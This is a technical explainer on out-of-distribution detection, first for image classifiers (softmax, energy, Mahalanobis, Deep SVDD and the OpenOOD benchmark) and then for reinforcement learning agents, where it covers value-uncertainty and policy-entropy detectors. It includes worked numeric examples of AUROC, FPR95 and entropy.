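# Out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning: judging whole scenarios instead of single inputs

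## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why would a reinforcement learning agent need it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained machine learning system in use receives data that differ from its training data. Data that follow the same probability distribution as the training data are in distribution (ID). Developers often assume that a system will receive only ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. It suits a board game, whose rules stay fixed, but not a car, which may encounter thicker fog than its developers anticipated or be driven in another country.

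Most research on out-of-distribution detection concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A reinforcement learning agent instead chooses a long series of actions, and its detector needs to identify situations the agent can't handle.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings (the environment) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it must learn by trial and error which behavior brings reward in the long run. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a robot arm that picks up objects and places them elsewhere. Its actions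 might be the voltages applied to its joint motors, and its observations might be the latest joint angles and velocities. The reward might be +1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky movement.

The formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, write it as a tuple of five parts, M = (S, A, r, f, μ₀):

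- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- r is the reward function, which assigns a number to taking a given action in a given state.
- f is the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and action, or the probabilities of the possible next states where chance plays a part.
- μ₀ is the distribution that supplies the starting state.

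"Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. For the robot arm, the state must include velocities as well as positions, because a box at rest and a box in flight can occupy the same spot. An agent may not see the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it.

A transition is one step of interaction: a state, the action taken and the state that follows. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

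G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In one of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. Arriving after 15 steps gives a return of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and arriving after 17 steps gives 0.84, so the quicker route is better. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

"Expected" means averaged over the episodes that the task produces, and this is where the training distribution comes in. The probability of a particular episode is a product of the probabilities of its steps:

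p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = μ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · f(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

A policy that scores well in training has done so only under one particular μ₀ and f. The training objective does not measure how the policy would behave under others.

### A frozen policy gives no warning

In the usual workflow that Haider and colleagues describe, developers train the agent until its performance is acceptable, then freeze the policy's parameters and deploy the agent. From then on, the policy is a fixed function that returns an action for any input of the right format.

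In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land safely. Their policy reads eight numbers: the lander's position, its velocity, its tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. A neural network computes a value for each of these four actions, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. If the network is given eight numbers that no real descent could produce, it still computes four values and the policy still takes an action, because the values estimate future reward and don't measure how familiar the input is.

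For this reason Haider and colleagues write that such systems fail silently. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already proposed detection as a way to prevent silent failures, for example by handing control to a human supervisor. Six years later, Mittag and colleagues still start from the premise that a trained policy offers no assurance outside its training distribution. Giving the agent a learned model that predicts how its world behaves does not remove the risk. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues warn that the performance of such agents can drop sharply when the mechanics of the world suddenly change.

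Haider and colleagues list several reasons a situation may be unfamiliar to an agent: the environment changed after training, the agent never explored that part of an unchanged environment, or it failed to learn something during training, for instance because its network was too small. More testing in the training environment could in principle reveal the gaps in exploration and learning, but it can't reveal changes that haven't happened yet. Detecting those requires a check that runs while the agent is in use.

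### Score, threshold and response

A detector that performs this check has three parts: an anomaly score, a threshold and a response.

The anomaly score is a number that increases as the data look stranger. In the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, each detector processes thirty episodes from the undisturbed environment, then produces one score per time step of a new episode. A simple score is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state.

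The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Developers have no examples of future surprises, so they set it using only normal data. Haider and colleagues set it so that 99% of the time steps in a separate set of normal data score below it. One normal step in a hundred will still trigger an alarm. That means an average of five false alarms over 500 steps, the maximum length of an episode in the LunarLander benchmark. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, but the detector then reacts later to real problems or misses them. One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues test uses the highest score on held-out normal data as its threshold.

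The response is what follows an alarm. Hodge and colleagues mention human intervention, a safe fallback mechanism and, in the longer term, updates to the data and the model. A fallback policy takes over from the trained policy. Haider and colleagues use the simplest one available, which stops their simulated robot arm from moving. That is reasonable for an arm above a table, but a lander that switches off its engines falls. An alarm is useful only if the fallback starts early enough and handles the situation better than the trained policy would have.

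Researchers mostly compare detectors using two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal items flagged as the threshold varies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes this area as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher score than a normal one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.0. FPR95 is the share of normal items a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies, so a lower value is better.

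Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to five normal and four anomalous items:

| Items | Scores |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Anomalous | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC is the fraction of anomalous-normal pairs in which the anomalous item has the higher score. Four anomalous items and five normal ones make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The anomaly at 0.35 scores higher than three normal items, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 score higher than all five. That gives 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

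Catching at least 95% of four anomalies means catching all four, so the threshold for FPR95 must be just below 0.35. Two of the five normal items, at 0.40 and 0.70, are above it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

The same scores give an AUROC of 0.85, which sounds respectable, and an FPR95 of 40%, a false positive rate that would make the detector hard to use. Much of this difference comes from the one anomaly that scored 0.35. Without it, AUROC would rise to 14/15, or 0.93, and FPR95 would halve to 20%. Neither figure gives the detector's performance at the threshold in use. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, it would flag no normal items and miss half the anomalies. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a permitted false positive rate at a stated detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

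FPR95 also has a second, reversed definition. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the share of anomalous items that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. On the invented scores, accepting all five normal items means accepting everything up to 0.70, including the anomalies at 0.35 and 0.60, so the result is 50% instead of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to papers that cite one another yet switch between the two definitions without explanation. Mittag and colleagues treat anomalies as the items to catch, as in the 40% calculation.

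AUROC and FPR95 both require someone to label each item as normal or anomalous. In reinforcement learning experiments, researchers usually base the label on whether they disturbed the environment, so a "false positive" is an alarm when they disturbed nothing. For a robot's operator, an alarm is also false if the policy handles the situation well, but neither measure counts that alarm as an error if the situation was new.

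### "Everything new is dangerous"

The operator wants to know which situations the agent can handle, but has no direct way to look this up. Unlike a photograph of a dog, an action in the middle of an episode usually has no correct label, as Haider and colleagues point out, and the reward signal is seldom available once the agent is in use.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, describes a way around the difficulty of determining which situations an agent can handle. Under the "everything new is dangerous" assumption, any situation the agent did not encounter in training counts as beyond its abilities, so the task becomes identifying which situations the agent knows.

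Checking whether a situation resembles training requires only a record of training, with no examples of failure and no theory of what the agent can do. Haider and colleagues also note that, in its strictest form, the assumption permits firm safety guarantees, because the agent acts only in conditions where its behavior is already known. These guarantees are only as good as that behavior. A policy that sometimes drops the box in training will sometimes drop it in use, and a novelty detector will not flag those failures because the conditions are familiar.

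The assumption disregards generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision. A robot arm that halts whenever somebody changes the lamp above its table does no damage, but it also fails to move its boxes. Taken literally, the assumption would rule out nearly everything. In their simulated task, the box starts at a random place in each episode, so even an ordinary episode will hardly ever repeat a recorded state exactly. The designer of a usable detector therefore has to decide how much difference from the record to allow, and of what kind, which brings back part of the question about ability that the assumption was meant to avoid.

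In an article, Fraunhofer illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned to stack toy cubes. After training, somebody replaces one of the cubes with a bigger cube or a sphere. Both objects look different from anything in training, so a strict detector that works from the camera image flags both. But according to Fraunhofer, only the sphere is beyond the agent, since the skill of stacking cubes should carry over to a larger one. Loosening the detector until it accepts the big cube is unsafe because it may then accept the sphere too. Fraunhofer calls the "everything new is dangerous" assumption "quite limiting" and concludes that, with no classes to check against, one has to label entire scenarios as in or out of distribution, where a scenario is the situation of an episode as a whole.

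The blocks are only a drawing, and the article reports no trained agent or success rates. Its judgment of the two objects relies on intuition about what a stacking skill should cover, and that intuition may be wrong. A bigger cube may not fit the gripper, and when Haider and colleagues later tested a simulated arm on a related task, the arm had more trouble with the bigger box than with the sphere.

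## How does novelty detection work for a classifier trained on labelled images?

A classifier learns from images that are each labelled with the name of a class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. An image counts as new if it shows something that doesn't belong to any of the training classes.

Most detectors work with numbers that the trained network computes when it classifies an image. The network processes the image in layers, and the last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers called the image's features. The network uses these features to compute one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

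### New classes and new appearances

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of change in the inputs X and their labels Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but the classes stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats receives a sketch of a cat. Under semantic shift, P(Y) also changes because new classes appear, as when that classifier receives a picture of an apple. Hodge and colleagues add that P(Y|X) stays constant under covariate shift, so an image keeps its correct label. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

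According to Yang and colleagues, most detection research targets only semantic shift. Developers expect a good classifier to recognize the sketched cat, so they treat failing to do so as a lack of robustness. If "apple" is not among a classifier's answers, it cannot name the apple correctly, and the only good response is to reject the picture. Yang and colleagues make an exception for models not designed to transfer, such as game-playing reinforcement learning agents, which they think should refuse to act in any environment that differs from the training environment. This repeats the assumption that everything new is dangerous.

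*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent and gives a use for detecting each. A vision system trained without images of bicycles needs a semantic detector to flag one. At night, the same system may recognize objects less reliably even when they all belong to classes it was trained on, so a covariate detector is useful too.

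### Scores from the classifier's output

The softmax function gives class i, with logit zᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks computes the logits 5, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 152.1, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4/152.1 = 0.98. For a second image, the logits are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.72 and 2.46, which sum to 8.50, so the top probability is 3.32/8.50 = 0.39, close to the 0.33 that a three-way tie would give.

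*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using this top probability, called the maximum softmax probability, to test whether an input is familiar. Subtracting it from 1 gives an anomaly score, which is 0.02 for the first image and 0.61 for the second. The method works on any trained classifier without retraining. In the paper's experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

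The top probability is unreliable when taken literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%. The probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher.

Softmax also discards information. Subtract 3 from each logit of the first image, giving 2, −2 and −3, and the probabilities do not change at all, since only the differences between logits matter. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level by using the energy score:

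E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A higher energy means the image is less like the training images. The original logits 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of −5.02 and the lowered logits give −2.02, although the top probability is 0.98 in both cases. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image has a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number has a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

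Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. The training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, which alone determine the loss. The case for energy therefore rests on experiments. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, switching from softmax to energy cut the share of novel images accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%, averaged over six datasets. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

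### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, go back one step, from the logits to the features. They assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around a center, and that all the clouds have the same shape. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record their features h(x).
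2. For each class c, average the features of its images to get the class mean m_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary and vary together around their own class means.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The resulting score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over c of (h(x) − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − m_c)

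The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1 and the class mean is (0, 0), the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4, so the second point is much more unusual.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photos of house numbers as the novel images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. The Mahalanobis score reached 96% only when they also adjusted each image slightly before scoring and used a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network.

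One can also compute a Mahalanobis distance without classes by pooling all the data around a single mean, as Mittag and colleagues do for the recorded states of their lander. For a classifier, that would discard much of the information in the labels. A point halfway between the cats and the trucks could lie close to the overall mean even if there are no training images near it.

### Detectors trained without labels

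Other detectors need only a collection of normal examples. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD (Support Vector Data Description), which trains a network φ to map normal images close to a fixed point c. In its simpler form, training minimizes the average squared distance

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

plus a penalty on large network weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its own squared distance, ‖φ(x) − c‖². To bring varied images together at one point, the network has to pick up what they have in common, and an image without those common traits should end up farther away.

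The network could trivially minimize this distance by outputting c for every image, normal or not. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They prevent it by removing the constant terms that networks usually add in each layer, avoiding activation functions that level off at a nonzero value, and fixing c before training. They set c to the average output of the network, with its starting weights, on a sample of training images. Those weights come from an autoencoder they trained beforehand.

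An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck, and it can also be used as a detector by itself. An encoder compresses the image x into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from them. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained only on normal images should rebuild those well and others badly. Ruff and colleagues explain that how well this works depends largely on the size of the bottleneck. With no compression, the network can copy anything, including anomalies. If it has to compress every image into a single value, the best it can do is return the average image. Mittag and colleagues also list as a limitation that their own autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well.

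Ruff and colleagues tested both methods by treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.51 for birds, which is about chance, to 0.76 for ships, and the autoencoder ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. Older methods without deep networks did better than both on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Ruff and colleagues note that the images in these classes share a simple overall layout or color, such as the horizontal division into street and sky in most truck pictures. A detector trained on these pictures may be learning the background as much as the truck, since nothing in its training marks the truck as the relevant part of the image.

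### What the labels contribute

Labels therefore serve three purposes. They define novelty, since an image is novel if its class was absent from training. They shape the features, because a network trained to distinguish cats from trucks learns to respond to the differences between them. They also provide the ground truth about which test images belong to new classes.

The detectors differ in how much they rely on labels to compute a score:

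| Detector | Anomaly score | Features learned from labels? | Class labels needed to fit the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 minus the top class probability | Yes | No |
| Energy | Minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class mean | Yes | Yes, for the class means |
| Deep SVDD | Distance to a fixed center | No | No |
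| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | No | No |

Even the last two depended on labels in the experiments of Ruff and colleagues, who used the labels to build a training set from a single class, such as cats, and to mark the other animals and vehicles as anomalies.

### How OpenOOD tests detectors

Researchers long tested their detectors on different datasets, which made the results hard to compare. The OpenOOD benchmark standardizes the comparison, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its current protocol. A classifier trains on one dataset, and the detector then scores a mixture of that dataset's test images and images from other datasets that show none of its classes. Avoiding overlap with CIFAR-10's classes meant deleting 1,203 images from one of the other datasets and 1,305 from another.

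Many detectors have settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues tune them on separate novel images, from classes that do not appear in the final test. They say that some earlier researchers, including Lee and colleagues, tuned on the test samples themselves, which can make results look too good. Lee and colleagues had reported that their method also worked well when tuned only on training data.

OpenOOD divides novelty into near and far. For CIFAR-10, near novelty is photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, and far novelty is digits, textures and scenes. The original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), says that near datasets have only semantic shift, while far datasets also have obvious covariate shift. A detector can therefore do well on far novelty by noticing that the images look different, without recognizing that their classes are new. Zhang and colleagues add a harder, full-spectrum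 setting in which detectors must also accept altered images of known classes.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to rank novelty by meaning for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover much of the visible world. They instead sorted the datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, so near novelty is harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how they defined it.

### Near novelty remains difficult

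Two papers give a sense of the current range of results on OpenOOD. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the plain softmax score, averaged separately over the near and far datasets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and reports results for individual datasets.

| Detector | Known classes | AUROC, near novelty | AUROC, far novelty |
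|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Softmax | CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 (digits) |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-100 | 0.84 (CIFAR-10) | 1.00 (digits) |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | 0.84 (NINCO, a hand-picked set) | 0.97 (textures) |

The CLIP-based detector almost never confuses a digit with a photograph of an object, but it is far from perfect on unfamiliar kinds of objects. CLIP has also probably seen many of the supposedly novel classes in the enormous collection of captioned images it was trained on, so "novel" has a looser meaning here. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score detects far novelty slightly less well than near novelty, so a large visual difference does not guarantee easy detection. To catch 95% of near novelty, the softmax detector must also wrongly flag 48% of familiar images on CIFAR-10 and 55% on CIFAR-100.

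How well each score ranks against the others depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but differed in training method, and no detector was best throughout. Detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to the level of the standard classifier, 76%, and then declined slightly, although researchers had often assumed that a more accurate classifier makes a better detector. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, narrow the range of the top logits, so the logits for familiar and novel images overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that rely on the classifier's output.

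Detectors need further adjustment when applied to other kinds of data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural-image datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet, so it searches for new settings on each benchmark.

### Do these scores measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot solve the problem. The softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are unusual. None of these scores measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

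In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues used a classifier trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. They then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped.

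Uncertainty can also make familiar images look new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the logits to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Larger models might learn richer features than a classifier with three classes. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, over 5% error remained on difficult near novelty. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Real detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier because they have no way to identify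 in advance which features will matter.

Modeling the training data directly, without a classifier, is open to the same objection. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. Familiar values follow a bell curve centered at 0, and novel values follow one centered at 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score, although novel values are far more common at +2. A model centered far to the left would fit the training data very poorly but separate the two groups better, because it would give larger values higher novelty scores. Which modeling errors matter depends on what the novel data look like, and the training data contain no information about that.

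Hendrycks and Gimpel had claimed less for their score, which answers part of this criticism. They accepted that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence and claimed only that novel images tend to receive lower ones, often by enough to be useful. A score can work through such a correlation without measuring novelty itself, and Li and colleagues grant that existing methods sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results. But a correlation can fail when conditions change, and Krumpl and colleagues found that this one weakened when only the training of the network changed.

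Li and colleagues also examined several remedies. One trains the classifier to have low confidence on a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of their tests of new classes, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Another trains several networks and treats differences between their predictions as a warning. With more training data the predictions converge, even though some objects are still missing from that data.

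The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works if developers can anticipate what novel inputs will look like. Li and colleagues doubt that this is possible in a setting such as autonomous driving, where the surprises are different each time.

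## What breaks when these methods are applied to an agent?

Novelty detection for image classifiers rests on five assumptions that can all fail for an agent: there is a fixed list of classes, each image has one right label, images come from outside the system, they are independent of one another, and one image is enough to decide whether it is novel.

### Actions are not classes

For an agent, novelty can't mean a missing class, because a policy chooses actions instead of classes. Suppose a moose steps onto the road in front of a driving policy that never met one in training. A classifier without the class "moose" has no correct answer to give, but the policy has one, because braking is already among its actions. A situation can also be new when every object in view is familiar, for example if the brakes lose half their power.

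Driving and manipulation tasks often have several right answers. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. A robot trained this way may pick up object A, B or C first, grasp it from the side or from above, and pass an obstacle on the left or the right. One of the paper's tasks, stacking three blocks, has six acceptable arrangements, so it is not a sign of failure when a policy divides its probability among them.

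Detectors that predict what happens next also have trouble when there are several right actions. A car behind a parked van may wait or pull out, and a model given only the current state must allow for both. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model's predictions then become so broad that an abnormal outcome can fall within them. Giving the model the agent's action narrows the predictions. In the paper's experiments, this improved the separation of normal from anomalous data by only 0.010 and led to detection six steps earlier. The tested policies nearly always took the same action in a given state, so the action added little information. The gain might be larger for policies that vary their actions more.

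### The agent shapes what it sees

A classifier has no influence on which picture comes next, but Mittag and colleagues point out that every action an agent takes changes the states it will visit. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that drives over a shelf because somebody has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. Moving the shelf was one small change, and the agent caused the later ones by driving over it.

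The probability of an episode depends on the policy π at every step, so two policies have different input distributions even in the same environment. Because the policy keeps changing during training, "the training distribution" is ambiguous. It can mean everything the agent met while learning or only what the finished policy meets in the training environment. For example, an operator would want an alarm when a lander tumbles toward the ground. That situation is familiar in the first sense, because the lander crashed early in training, but unfamiliar in the second.

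Successive inputs are also not independent, so the false alarm rate per step does not determine how often the agent has to stop. The earlier threshold, which 1% of normal steps exceed, gives an average of five false alarms per 500-step episode. If the steps were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3% of normal episodes would have at least one. But successive camera frames are nearly identical, so false alarms come in runs. In one episode out of ten, the arm might hold an odd but harmless pose for fifty steps and cause fifty false alarms, while the other nine episodes have none. The average is still five, but the detector interrupts 10% of episodes instead of 99%.

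Anomaly scores can also change during an episode when nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues found that their scores vary considerably over a successful run and are often lowest at the start, so they let the threshold vary with time. Other detectors instead flag the normal start of an episode, because few recorded states look like it.

Finally, a single input may not contain the evidence that a scenario is out of distribution. A car's weak brakes, for example, become apparent only when the driver presses the pedal and the car slows too gradually, so no single photograph can show them. Similarly, if a fault delays a robot's sensor readings by half a second, each reading still looks normal on its own.

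A single unusual input can also be harmless. When Römer and colleagues judged each time step separately, their detector flagged most successful runs as failures. Summing the scores over a sliding window of recent steps greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

### Why uncertainty about actions is different

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

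H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

If a driving policy can pass a familiar obstacle equally well on either side, it gives each action a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2 = 0.69. If the same policy then enters a state it has never met and gives one action a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. Any alarm threshold between these two values flags the familiar state and misses the unfamiliar one.

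Random behavior usually lowers reward, so training sharpens the policy's action probabilities in the states the agent visits. It does not keep them flat in other states, and the network uses the same weights for all states. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adds that policy networks share the overconfidence of classifiers. Softmax can produce a sharp peak for an input unlike any in training.

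Variance, a natural measure of uncertainty for continuous actions such as steering, can be even more misleading. Suppose a competent policy steers a car around an obstacle by moving 1 meter left or 1 meter right with equal probability. The variance of its action is 1. An uninformed policy that picks a position uniformly at random between −1 and +1 has a variance of only 1/3, so it appears less uncertain than the competent one.

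Römer and colleagues therefore sort sampled actions into bins and compute the entropy. With twenty bins of 10 centimeters, the clueless policy uses all twenty and correctly gets a higher entropy (ln 20 = 3.0) than the competent one, which uses two (ln 2 = 0.69). The measure still misses a policy that is confidently wrong. In their five tasks, a detector that required both unfamiliar observations and high action entropy caught 91% of failures, so confident failures were uncommon. However, their policies learn to reproduce the variety in human demonstrations, while a policy trained on rewards may settle on one action in each situation.

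### Uncertainty about value

Despite these differences, early detectors for agents carried over classifier methods fairly directly. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues introduced UBOOD, which measures uncertainty about value. It suits agents whose network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Measuring uncertainty about value avoids the problem of the obstacle with two good sides. If the network has learned that passing on either side is worth 50, its uncertainty about both values can be low even though they are equal.

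UBOOD relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and more data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so training reduces it for the situations the agent meets. What remains high should be unfamiliar. The most successful versions estimate it with an ensemble:

1. Give the network ten output heads, which share two hidden layers.
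2. Train each head on a random 70% or so of the experience, or let all heads see everything and differ only in their starting weights.
3. In a new state, compute ten estimates of the value of the chosen action and use their variance as the anomaly score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the mean score on training data by more than one standard deviation.

The variance is about 4 if the ten estimates differ from their mean by about 2, and about 400 if they differ by about 20. The threshold is lenient, since 16% of the training scores would exceed it if they followed a bell curve.

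One test used a grid of twelve columns and four rows, divided by a wall with two openings. In training, the agent started somewhere in columns 0–4 and had to reach a goal in columns 7–11. Each test configuration moved the starting range one column further right and the goal range one column further left, and changed nothing else. The other test moved only the landing pad in LunarLander, in similar steps.

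Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). On the grid, the ensemble versions scored from 0.674 on the mildest change to 0.958 on the fifth configuration. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.903, also on the fifth configuration. A third version, which estimated uncertainty by running one network 40 or 80 times with random parts switched off, failed, scoring from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on LunarLander.

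The low score on the mildest change may be due more to the labels than to the detector. That configuration puts the start in columns 1–5 and the goal in columns 6–10. Four of the five columns in each range also occurred in training, so 4/5 × 4/5 = 64% of the combinations could have occurred in training, yet all are labeled out of distribution. If the test contained as many normal as anomalous samples, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, close to the reported 0.674. By the fifth configuration, neither range overlaps with training.

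As the changes grew, the agents' returns fell and the ensembles' uncertainty rose. This is encouraging for an operator, who cares about performance. But novelty and difficulty increased together in these tests, so the results cannot show whether the uncertainty score tracks novelty or difficulty. A test with the goal in a new place that the agent still reaches easily would distinguish between them.

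### Entropy of the policy

UBOOD needs a network that estimates action values, but many agents instead have a network that outputs action probabilities. For these agents, *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposes PEOC, a method that uses the entropy of those probabilities as the anomaly score. Its premise is that good behavior is mostly not random, so training has to lower the entropy in the states the agent encounters.

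The researchers tested PEOC on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles, chasms and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 policies on only four levels each and kept the 8 that reached the maximum return. States from those four levels counted as familiar, and states from newly generated levels as novel. The rules, controls and objective stayed the same.

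| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| Two detectors based on generative adversarial networks | 0.69 and 0.65 |

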